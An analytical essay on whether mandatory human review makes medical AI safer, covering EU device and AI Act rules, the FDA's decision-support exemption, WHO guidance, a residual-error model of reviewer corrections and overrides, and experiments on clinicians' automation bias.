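MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association, supports the move. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of a company that develops AI pathology software to detect cancer. The MDR already requires the company to demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. The association argues that a separate procedure for the AI component would repeat this work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check". It makes the same argument about glucose monitors that contain AI, on the grounds that the risk to the patient cannot be separated from the device.

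The argument is partly persuasive for Article 14. A supplier that has tested whether clinicians understand its software, considered foreseeable misuse and built in protective measures has done much of what Article 14 requires, and a second set of documents about the same reject button would have no benefit.

Critics answer that the AI Act already allows for this. The legal scholars Hannah van Kolfschooten, Barry Solaiman and Daria Onitiu wrote Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* in March 2026 to oppose an earlier attempt to make the same move. The paper points out that manufacturers can include the Act's requirements in their existing device assessment. If that works as intended, manufacturers answer additional questions within the same procedure. The scholars also argue that device law was not made for problems such as biased training data and unequal results across groups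 of patients. In their view, rewriting the Act's safeguards sector by sector would cause delay and inconsistency rather than simplify the rules.

Their best argument is that many risks arise when clinicians use a device in the hospital, while the MDR deals mainly with manufacturers. Neither of MedTech Europe's examples addresses those risks. The pathology company can prove that its software finds cancer, but it cannot know whether the laboratory that buys the software will have one pathologist for 50 slides a day or for 500. Article 26 duplicates nothing in the MDR, so duplication cannot justify removing it.

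Germany's medical association, the Bundesärztekammer (2026), also notes in its July opinion on the proposal that the MDR has no concept of a deployer and therefore no duties for one. The association asked for a revision of the MDR in 2022 and supports the proposal's general aims. But it insists that doctors remain responsible for the whole process of diagnosis and treatment and cannot delegate its supervision, least of all to an AI. It wants the AI Act's requirements, including human oversight and the deployer's duties, written into the MDR itself. Failing that, it asks that the Commission "adopt" those requirements rather than take them into account, because the Commission could take a requirement into account and still lower it.

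The association also warns of a gap when the AI Act's rules no longer cover devices and the new rules do not yet exist. It asks lawmakers to delay the move until the new rules are in force. That would be wise, although for the clinic the gap would largely continue the present situation.

The proposal would delete the MDR's requirement that manufacturers keep enough financial cover for claims over defective products. The Bundesärztekammer objects that if lawmakers weaken the checks before sale, they should strengthen patients' rights afterwards. It cites the scandal over PIP breast implants, in which compulsory insurance paid for victims in France but not for those abroad. A patient whose tuberculosis the software missed could likewise go uncompensated if the supplier went bankrupt.

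### The health committee's vote

The European Parliament has already tried once to move medical devices to Section B. Medical Device Network reports that a large majority voted for the move on 26 March 2026, during work on the Digital Omnibus, and quotes one observer who welcomed the idea but expected a "disorderly transition". The Council, which represents the member states, wanted the AI Act to keep applying to devices directly. In May, MedTech Europe conceded that the Council had prevailed and called the revision of the MDR "the critical vehicle" for the remaining concerns. Parliament approved the omnibus in June without the move.

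On 3 December 2026, Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on that revision, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported the same day. The committee largely kept the Commission's proposal and added some changes, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

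The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, responded that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety, and warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its objection suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B in some form. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since some of the association's members earn money as notified bodies and MedTech Europe's members benefit from avoiding independent checks. This is a reason to judge their arguments on the merits, and the critics have the better argument about the deployer's duties.

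The vote does not change the law. Parliament intends to vote on its position in early 2027 (Council of the EU, 2026) and must then agree on a text with the Council. The outcome is uncertain because the Council has just defended applying the AI Act directly to devices.

### An American exemption that relies on the reviewer

In the United States, the presence of a reviewer can decide whether software counts as a medical device at all. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that the Food and Drug Administration issued in January 2026, explains an exemption that Congress created in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria:

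- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from another measuring system.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

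The clinic's X-ray software fails the first criterion because it analyses images. An American supplier would therefore have to comply with the FDA's device rules, no matter how many radiologists checked the software's results.

Now suppose the clinic also buys a program that reads patients' notes and recommends an antibiotic for pneumonia, and that is designed to show the facts and the guideline passage it used. If it meets the other criteria, the program is not a device, and the FDA does not review it before sale. A rival program that gives the same recommendations without showing their basis is a device. Both programs might be wrong 5% of the time, but their classification differs because of the assumption that a reader who sees the basis for a recommendation can check it.

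The idea behind this is sensible. A doctor who looks up a dose in a textbook can judge whether the passage applies to the patient, and nobody expects the FDA to approve textbooks. The program works much like a textbook when the clinician really does examine the basis for its recommendation.

However, the exemption depends on what the software enables and what its supplier intends, not on whether anyone has time to read the guideline passage. The program remains exempt even if the clinician spends 18 seconds on each recommendation. The law has then removed the regulator's check because of a nominal one, and nobody independent may ever have examined how often the program is wrong. In the EU, by contrast, adding a reviewer does not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class.

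The FDA has recognised part of this problem. In its September 2022 guidance, which it replaced in 2026, it considered automation bias more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options. It considered the bias stronger in urgent situations, where the user has too little time to consider other information, and therefore treated software for time-critical decisions as a device. Its examples included programs that alert staff to a life-threatening condition such as sepsis, the type of alert Melissa Beebe received in Sacramento.

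That reasoning follows from the fourth criterion, since nobody can independently review a recommendation without enough time. However, it is based on the urgency of the medical decision, and a staff shortage also leaves too little time to review decisions that are not urgent. A patient with mild pneumonia can wait an hour for an antibiotic, but a clinician with 200 recommendations to approve in that hour cannot spend it all on that patient.

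The 2026 version is also more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Suppliers therefore do not have to add inappropriate alternatives, but the FDA had previously linked single recommendations to automation bias.

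The exemption covers only recommendations to professionals. Software for patients or their caregivers can still be a device, and the FDA's existing digital health policies apply to it. A nurse counts as a professional, though, even for recommendations in a field where the nurse has no training.

### Software that the FDA has cleared to decide alone

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device it had allowed to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. The software analyses photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. Staff get one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or repeat the screening in a year. A primary care practice with no eye specialist can therefore use it.

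The manufacturer of IDx-DR could not rely on a reviewer to catch the device's errors, so it had to show how many there were. The FDA's special conditions for this type of device include clinical data on sensitivity and specificity, software tests, and a plan for judging later changes. The manufacturer tested IDx-DR in a trial in primary care practices before it could sell the device.

The conditions also cover the people still needed to take the photographs, because a blurred image can spoil the result. The manufacturer must provide a training programme for these operators and test whether it improves their performance. The task is narrow enough for ordinary staff to learn, and the regulator asks for evidence that people can do it.

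Eye software that claims to need no reviewer faces a demanding examination, whereas a program that relies on a reviewer, such as the antibiotic program, may face none. This is uncomfortable because an autonomous program with a measured sensitivity could be safer for an understaffed clinic than an exempt one whose safety depends on a specialist the clinic has never employed. However, the two programs do different jobs, and it is much easier to test whether a retina shows disease than whether an antibiotic was the best choice for a particular patient.

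The FDA still scrutinizes some devices that have a human reader. For software that marks suspicious areas on an image for a radiologist, it often expects a study comparing radiologists' performance with and without the software. Such a study measures the reader and the software together, so its results apply to a clinic only if the clinic's readers have similar skills and time to those in the study.

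### WHO's guidance on human control

The World Health Organization (WHO) writes its AI guidance for governments, developers and health services in countries with very different numbers of doctors. The guidance is not binding, but ministries and regulators without the staff to write their own rules may well borrow from it.

The main text is WHO's 2021 guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health. One of its six principles, autonomy, requires that people remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. How much oversight a system needs may depend on its risks, but the oversight should always be meaningful. WHO suggests that people could decide whether to use AI for a particular decision, vary the amount of human discretion, and make sure that a clinician can override the result.

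The hypothetical clinic could decide in one meeting not to use the software for children, but overriding wrong results requires someone who can recognise them to check the software's output 200 times a day.

The 2021 guidance also uses the term "human warranty", which means that professionals, patients and designers together identify the critical points, upstream and downstream of the algorithm, at which people should supervise it. This is broader than a guarantee that a person vouches for every result. The aim is to keep the system medically effective, open to questioning and ethically responsible as it develops. People might supervise the choice of training images, the decision to launch, and the software's performance in use.

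Human warranty therefore allows most individual results to go unreviewed. One of the clinic's supervision points could be the 12 images that its clinician has time to re-read carefully each day. WHO does not specify how many supervision points a system needs, how often people should check them or what error rate should make them stop the system, so a health service could also call a nominal check human warranty. The idea is promising for places with few staff, but no one can tell whether a service has put it into practice until these numbers are set.

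WHO says those responsible for AI should ensure that appropriately trained people use it under appropriate conditions. It also wants governments and companies to prepare health workers for how AI will change their jobs. A short course can teach a nurse what the X-ray software's score means, but a country that lacks radiologists will need more than a year to train enough of them.

In its 2021 guidance, WHO expects that AI could widen access to care in poor countries and rural areas, where patients often struggle to see a health professional. It also warns that systems trained mainly on data from rich countries may perform badly elsewhere. This is a problem for any rule that relies on human review, because the clinics with the most to gain from the software may have the fewest people able to notice its mistakes, and the software may make more mistakes there.

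WHO's 2023 publication on regulatory considerations is aimed more at regulators than at clinicians. It covers documentation, risk management over a product's whole life, intended use and validation, data quality, privacy, and cooperation among the parties involved. It includes human intervention among the matters developers should address when managing risk, and it encourages closer monitoring of high-risk systems after deployment. This approach is useful for an understaffed clinic because a regulator or supplier can do much of the work centrally, and one good validation study could serve many more clinics than a careful reviewer can.

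In January 2024 WHO added guidance on large multimodal models, which can take several types of input, such as text and images, and generate new content. It reissued the guidance in 2025. WHO warns of automation bias in both professionals and patients, who may overlook a model's errors or leave it to make difficult choices that they should make themselves. It advises governments to have a regulatory agency assess and approve such models for health care, "as resources permit". When an organisation deploys a model on a large scale, WHO also recommends mandatory audits and impact assessments by independent third parties, with published results broken down by type of user.

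Audits of this sort are more promising than another warning about automation bias because they do not depend on the hurried clinician. The phrase "as resources permit" is realistic, but it reveals the approach's greatest weakness. A country that cannot staff its clinics may not be able to staff a regulator either, and patients could then have neither an effective reviewer nor an approved product. Even wealthier countries have gaps. In a WHO survey of its European region, published in 2025, only four of the 50 responding countries had liability standards for AI in health.

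### Where no qualified reviewer exists

WHO's general guidance contains no rule for a clinic that has nobody qualified to review an AI system's output. The principle about trained people and appropriate conditions can be read as advice not to use the system there, but the passages about access for rural communities seem to support using it. The idea of varying human discretion is compatible with either reading. None of the three documents gives a figure for how accurate X-ray software must be before a district without a radiologist may rely on it.

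WHO could defend this because its general guidance covers everything from appointment systems to cancer diagnosis, and a single threshold would make little sense. The harm of going without the software also varies. A clinic that can get a radiologist's report tomorrow should probably wait for it rather than use an unreviewed result. Where nobody would otherwise read the X-ray, software that finds 80% of tuberculosis cases may help many patients even though it misses the rest. Whether to use unreviewed results also depends on the disease, the software's accuracy and what happens after a positive result, so the decision belongs in guidance on specific uses.

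WHO recommends that tuberculosis programmes may use software in place of human readers when screening people aged 15 or over with chest X-rays.

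## Arguments about why required checks fail, and the replies

A human check can make an AI system's results worse. Reviewers fix some of its errors, but they also change some correct outputs to wrong ones. An accurate system produces far more correct outputs than errors, so reviewers have far more chances to introduce an error than to fix one.

Let e be the AI's error rate, d the chance that the reviewer corrects an error, and f the chance that the reviewer overturns a correct output. After the check, a share e(1 − d) of all outputs is still wrong because the reviewer missed the error, and a share (1 − e)f is newly wrong because the reviewer introduced one. The residual error rate is the sum:

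e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The check therefore reduces errors only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f.

In the invented clinic, the error rate e is 5%, so ten of the day's 200 results are wrong and 190 are right. Suppose the hurried clinician corrects 40% of the errors and overturns 3% of the correct results. On average, the check then removes four errors and adds 5.7, which raises the error rate from 5% to 5.85%. If the clinician overturns only 1% of the correct results, about four fewer a day, the check adds 1.9 errors and lowers the rate from 5% to 3.95%.

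The clinic has 19 correct results for every wrong one, so d has to be more than 19 times f. If the supplier cut the software's error rate to 1%, d would have to be more than 99 times f.

| AI's error rate (e) | Errors corrected (d) | Correct outputs overturned (f) | Error rate after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 3% | 14.4% |
| 5% | 40% | 3% | 5.85% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 3.95% |
| 1% | 40% | 1% | 1.59% |
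| 1% | 80% | 1% | 1.19% |

A reviewer who improves the results of a mediocre system can therefore worsen those of a good one. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a survey of more than a hundred studies in which combining people with AI tended to reduce accuracy where the AI was better than the people, and to increase it where it was not. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI. Wrong overrides would help to explain this.

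The formula treats every question as having two possible answers, such as tuberculosis or no tuberculosis, so rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one. But a program that recommends antibiotics has many possible answers. A clinician might notice 40% of its errors but choose the right replacement for only half of those, which makes d 20%. With f at 1%, the error rate would fall only from 5% to 4.95%.

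The formula also gives a missed case of tuberculosis the same weight as a false alarm. In the version of the clinic where the software misses four patients and wrongly flags six, suppose a missed patient suffers ten times as much harm as someone with a false alarm. A cautious reviewer might find two of the missed patients and clear two false alarms, but send six more healthy people for further tests. Errors rise from 10 to 12, but total harm falls from 46 units to 30. A reviewer who is too quick to dismiss alarms might clear four false alarms but also dismiss two real cases the software had caught. Errors then fall from 10 to 8, while total harm rises from 46 units to 62.

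In practice, d and f also change with e and with the workload. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says automation bias is a particular risk under time pressure. It is also especially likely with reliable systems, so a better system may lower d while raising the standard d has to meet. The percentages in the table are invented, and only experiments can supply real ones.

### Rules that reassure without protecting

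Lawmakers seldom ask for any of these numbers. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none of the seven defines it.

Green argues that these policies have two flaws. The first is that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. Green considers finding those mistakes harder than making a prediction from scratch. This fits the faint shadow but not every error, since a clinician can spot a blank X-ray without being able to diagnose a difficult one. Green also concedes that child welfare staff in Allegheny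 County, Pennsylvania, were an exception, since they overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

Some policies are also contradictory. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a tool can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so courts have no reason to use one that may not change any.

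Other guidance treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its output. The formula shows the danger of using override counts as proof of diligence. If the clinic's manager demanded ten overrides a day, and the clinician had no time to review the results and picked ten at random, the clinician would on average fix half an error and create 9.5 new ones. The error rate would almost double, to 9.5%. Green argues that if an agency trusts an algorithm so little that it wants frequent overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

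The second flaw is that an ineffective check makes a bad system easier to adopt. Austria's employment service praises its job-seeker algorithm as objective and precise, but tells critics that the output is only a "second opinion" that a person reviews. Wilson and colleagues call such reassurance "humanwashing", after greenwashing. Green adds that even a perfect reviewer would not help if the use itself were unjust, as critics say of police facial recognition, because better quality control would only make the system harder to oppose.

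### Making agencies prove that oversight works

Green would require an agency to justify the whole arrangement, including both the algorithm and the human reviewer, in writing before using it for important decisions. He does not propose simply removing the reviewer and letting the algorithm run alone. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm could largely make decisions that follow fixed rules, and too much human involvement might even make them worse. An unreliable algorithm should have no part in decisions that need discretion. In cases between these two, people would decide by default, and the algorithm would assist only where research showed that it helped.

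If the plan relied on reviewers, the agency would need evidence that they could do the job. Researchers would first test how laypeople perform with the algorithm, which is quick and cheap, and then test practitioners in a laboratory. The agency would keep monitoring overrides after launch. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval since 2018 before they use surveillance technology.

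This puts the burden of proof in the right place, and the tests need not be expensive. To measure f, a supplier needs many correct results. With 100 of them, a clinician would spoil about one if f were 1% and three if it were 3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000, the clinician would spoil about 10 or 30. At 18 seconds each, 1,000 reviews take five hours, which several clinicians could share. The supplier would also have to include enough known errors to measure d. A small clinic could not organise this, but a supplier or regulator could do it once for many clinics, as long as the reviewers had the same 18 seconds and included people with the same training as the clinics' staff.

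The proposal fits government fraud detection better than the clinic. If Michigan had refused to launch MIDAS until someone proved that reviewers could catch its errors, far fewer people would have faced false accusations, and the agency could have kept investigating fraud by other means. But a clinic with nobody else to read its X-rays leaves patients with tuberculosis undiagnosed while it waits for proof. Regulators should consider the harm caused by waiting when they decide how much proof to demand.

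### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who cannot prevent an error may still be held responsible for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest to the technological system takes the blame, which protects the system.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the water supply, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

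Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made it worse, but managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe, and designers had built a control room that misled the operators. Elish's cases show how a true statement about the last person to act can draw attention away from everyone who acted earlier. Because the cases are famous accidents, they can't show how often operators take undeserved blame.

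Green gives a more recent example, in which Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators and insisted that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Hughes, Iacovides and colleagues apply the same concern to clinicians who use AI. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a consultant psychiatrist expects to be liable for following a harmful recommendation but does not know whether the hospital or software company would be liable too. The psychiatrist compares making decisions with AI to "standing on sand". In *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, clinicians say that software that writes up their consultations invented statements that "all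 sounded reasonable", so nobody could spot them without going back to the original conversation. The study calls the clinician a "legal shock absorber" for institutional failures. Interviews and complaints don't show how often courts blame clinicians, but fear of blame can itself change how people review.

Suppose the clinic's reviewer expects a lawsuit over any missed case of tuberculosis. The reviewer cannot improve the software or extend the hour available for review, but can send more healthy patients for further tests, which raises f. The supplier and the clinic's owners can reduce the errors, but they have less reason to if someone else pays for them. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability towards the people who make choices about AI products before a clinician sees an output.

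That incentive is a better reason for changing the law than sympathy for clinicians. Full immunity for reviewers would go too far, because it would also protect clinicians who had five minutes per image and spent the time on their phones. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* suggests a sensible division of responsibility. Developers would be responsible for stating the intended use, documenting limits and validating updates, and health care organisations for local testing, training and monitoring. Clinicians would remain responsible for interpreting an output in the light of the patient's condition. Under this division, the clinic's owners would be responsible for the 18-second reviews.

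### Doctors as the last line of defence

In May 2026, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued in *The BMJ* that relying on a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They point out that clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention, and would now also have to interpret opaque software for each patient. Scrutiny of these products varies widely. Radiology software is regulated as a medical device, while hospitals often develop emergency risk scores themselves without outside review, and general-purpose chatbots may also reach primary care unregulated. For some products, the doctor may therefore be the only safeguard rather than a final check after outside review.

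The article overstates the official position when it says the FDA, the EU and WHO all recommend that clinicians approve outputs before use. The FDA has authorised eye-screening software that needs no such approval, and Article 14 of the AI Act does not require it for most systems. The article's criticism still applies to the many products whose suppliers rely on a clinician to catch errors.

The *Lancet* viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues, published in June 2026, gives two reasons besides lack of time why such oversight fails, according to the summary that Pakenham-Walsh reproduces. AI can spread existing inequities on a huge scale, and a single reviewer, whom the rules treat as neutral, may not see harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Suppose the clinic's software misses most tuberculosis in older women from one minority, and one such patient comes in each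 month. The reviewer could study every image for five minutes and still not discover the pattern, which would be visible only in records from many clinics.

They propose three remedies:

- Clinicians would treat the AI as one voice in a joint deliberation about the patient.
- Communities would own the governance of these systems and could suspend harmful ones.
- Institutions that design and deploy the systems would carry liability that now falls on clinicians.

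Deliberation would probably improve care in a well-staffed hospital, but it takes even longer than a careful check, so the clinic could offer it to a few patients a day at most. A community board might need only a few hours a month, but its members would need data on errors to know when to suspend the software. Liability for institutions takes no clinical time, which makes it the most promising of the three for places with few staff. However, small clinics might give up the software unless their liability were limited or insured.

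*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2026) also argues that giving the physician final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality" of modern medicine. Price, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, cites software that seemed to detect pneumonia but had learned to recognise features of the hospital where its developers trained it. It failed at other hospitals, and a clinician looking at one X-ray could hardly have worked out why. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians narrow, well-defined review tasks for now. In the longer term, regulators would test medical AI for use with little clinical supervision, and experts would audit random samples of its work.

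### Patients whom the rule leaves out

Some legal scholars object that strictly requiring human review can deny people care. In remote parts of India, for example, health workers have used malaria-detection software because there were too few specialists to read blood samples. A rule that a specialist must approve each result would defeat the software's purpose. The scholars argue that the right to health covers both safety and access, and that regulators should not give up one to secure the other.

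One proposal would base regulation on the human right to science, which entitles everyone to benefit from scientific progress. The state would have to test and certify the software before anyone used it, and remove rules that block access without good reason. A public authority would take over the duty of oversight from the absent specialist.

The clinic can carefully review the images of 12 patients a day. If chosen at random, those patients would include 1.2 people with tuberculosis on average. Software with 80% sensitivity, used without review, would find 16 of the 20 people who have it. Its four missed cases and six false alarms are serious errors, but it is hard to see how leaving 188 people without any reading would be better.

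The calculation depends on the software being as accurate in the clinic as its supplier claims, and the right to science does not determine how accurate it must be. Like WHO's advice, the plan also needs a regulator that a poor country may be unable to staff. And a government could use the argument to justify permanently worse care for rural patients. Even so, the argument exposes a mistake in many defences of human review, which compare unreviewed software with a careful specialist when the patient's alternative to the software is no reading at all.

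### Replies to the critics

Medical Protection (2025), which supports doctors and dentists in legal disputes, summarises the usual case for a human reviewer as professional judgement, context and accountability, but questions whether reviewers provide them. These jobs have different requirements. Crootof and colleagues explain that a person who corrects errors needs the power to change the result, while one who justifies a decision needs to understand how the system reached it but does not need that power. Someone who is there only to absorb liability just has to be present. They also describe the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers add a person because people understand context and machines are consistent, but forget that the combination may bring out the weaknesses of both.

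The argument from context is still a good one. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that calculates a treatment's risk on the assumption that a blood transfusion will be available. A doctor may know that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman likewise argue that doctors must be the ones to weigh a patient's circumstances, however accurate AI becomes.

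Whether this reply holds at 18 seconds per image depends on what the reviewer already knows. Hart, the nurse who refused to act on a sepsis alert, had seen the patient's dialysis catheter and did not need to check the notes. The clinic's reviewer sees 200 images of people they may never have met, and opening a patient's notes would use up the 18 seconds. The clinic could instead send each result to the nurse treating the patient. That nurse might not be able to read the X-ray, but could notice that a patient the software had cleared was coughing blood.

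A reviewer might also stop a system that has failed completely. If the software usually flags about 22 patients a day and one morning flags 150, even someone who isn't a radiologist can see that something is wrong. A gradual decline, or a failure that leaves the daily count unchanged, is harder to notice. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a November 2026 trial in which only 12.5% of 48 physicians said without being asked that an AI for heart sounds had got worse, although its reliability had fallen from 90% to zero. The reply therefore holds for obvious breakdowns, but a person or an automatic alarm could watch the daily count for those without opening any of the 200 results.

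Patients also want someone to be answerable. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* reports a survey in which 92.3% of patients thought an endoscopist needed to oversee the AI. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, most patients cared less about who was responsible for the technology than about who would help them if a prediction was wrong. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients should be able to find out who is answerable, ask for reconsideration, learn the reasons and get a remedy.

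A clinician who spent 18 seconds on a result can be named as responsible for it, but probably can't give reasons for the decision and may not even remember the image. Once the problem comes to light, the patient needs someone with the time and authority to address it. Patients therefore still need a human who can answer for the result, but careful review on request, which the GDPR can require, would meet that need without a check of every case. It would not help patients who never learn that their result was wrong.

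*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reported in August that the American Medical Association (AMA) insists doctors must remain in the loop. Two months later the AMA published a framework on who should be responsible for failures, described in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026). Crootof and colleagues had already noted that professional bodies have jobs to protect. The AMA may still be right, but a rule that keeps doctors in the loop could protect their jobs without protecting patients. One participant in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, worried about a system that decided without human oversight but added, "that is the point of having the system, not so?"

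The remaining reply is that employers should hire more reviewers if the current ones have too little time. *Beyond Automation* argues that a process can stay "substantively machine-led" even with a human in it if conditions such as time and authority are missing. Accepting unreviewed software might also relieve governments of pressure to train staff. In the clinic, two more full-time clinicians could spend about five minutes on each image. If that raised d to 80% and kept f at 1%, the error rate would fall from 5% to 1.95%.

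This is a strong reply to an agency like the one that ran Robodebt, where managers set targets that left too little time for review. It is weaker for software that is wrong only 1% of the time, because even these careful reviewers would raise its error rate to 1.19%. In that case, the two new clinicians might do more good treating patients. The reply also doesn't justify the 18-second check, since its premise is that reviewers need more time. Where there is no radiologist to hire, a government can fund training posts, but it still has to decide how the clinic should use the software until the first trainees qualify.

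## What controlled experiments show about reviewers

Between June and August 2025, a group led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at LUMS, a university in Lahore, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult diagnostic advice from GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received the advice unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

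*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors scored an average of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, with credit given for good reasoning as well as for the right answer. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the group with sound advice and 76.1% of the time in the group with flawed advice.

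The averages understate the effect of the planted errors, because half of the advice in the flawed group was sound. If the doctors in that group did as well as the others on the three cases with sound advice, they got about 62% of the other three right. They would then have resisted the bad advice in most cases, but some may never have seen it, since NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

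The trial was small, and its AI was set up to be wrong half the time, ten times as often as the software in the invented clinic. Every doctor took the course and had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the course helped or whether flawed advice is worse than no AI.

Another trial by Qazi's group did include doctors without AI. According to LUMS, 58 doctors took the same kind of 20-hour course, and those who could use GPT-4o then scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those with conventional online resources. This 28-point gain is very large, and it came in a country with too few specialists and heavy patient loads.

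Both results can be true because they measure different things. Suppose an AI raises a doctor's score by 28 points on each of 19 cases and lowers it by 28 points on the twentieth, where the AI is wrong. The average rises by about 25 points, but the twentieth patient gets worse care than without the AI. A health ministry deciding whether to buy the AI should look mainly at the average, while anyone judging whether a doctor makes the AI safe has to look at the cases where the AI is wrong.

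In the trial of 58 doctors, the AI alone also outscored the doctors who used it, although the doctors did better in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed. This supports the argument that reviewers add context, but the doctors must have lost more on the other cases than they gained on these.

### Putting numbers into the formula

The residual-error model in the previous section requires the percentage of the AI's errors that a reviewer corrects and the percentage of its correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. A 2023 experiment provides both. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that 40 clinicians each checked the same 200 knee MRI scans for tears of the anterior cruciate ligament, a common sports injury, with and without AI, two weeks apart. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%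 with the AI.

The software was wrong on about 9% of the scans (e). The clinicians who used it still reached the right answer on about 67% of those (d), and reached a wrong answer on about 0.7% of the scans the software read correctly (f). For the check to reduce errors, d had to be more than about ten times f, and it was about a hundred times f. The error rate fell from 9% for the software alone to 3.6% with the clinicians' check.

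The clinicians did this in an average of 9.4 seconds per scan, about half the time the clinic's reviewer has for an X-ray. So a quick check is not always nominal. The task was unusually well suited to speed, though, because the clinicians had to answer one question about one ligament, and all of them worked in sports medicine or orthopaedics. A chest X-ray can show many different problems, and early tuberculosis may be hard to see.

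| Clinicians | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Seconds per scan alone | Seconds per scan with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports medicine experts (9) | 96.5% | 98.2% | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Sports medicine trainees (16) | 89.8% | 96.2% | 14.9 | 10.3 |
| Other orthopaedic clinicians (15) | 79.0% | 95.5% | 16.1 | 8.9 |

The clinicians with no training in sports medicine gained the most, which is encouraging for places without specialists. But they were orthopaedic doctors with at least five years' experience, so the result is little evidence about whether a nurse who has never learned to read a scan would benefit.

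The experiment is better known for its evidence of automation bias. Of the 290 mistakes that clinicians made with AI, 132 (45.5%) were on scans that they had read correctly on their own and that the AI had read wrongly. That share is high partly because using AI had reduced the total number of mistakes from about 1,000 to 290.

It may also include some ordinary inconsistency, since people who read the same scan twice sometimes change their minds. On scans that the AI misread, clinicians changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7% of all readings, but they also changed from wrong to right in 0.8%, which the AI's bad advice is unlikely to explain.

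None of the clinicians the researchers interviewed afterwards believed the AI had misled them, and one said its mistakes were obvious. A manager who asks reviewers whether they follow the software too readily is therefore unlikely to get a useful answer.

### Reviewing against the clock

Most of these experiments gave people as much time as they wanted, or at least several minutes per case. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. In this study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images had a time limit.

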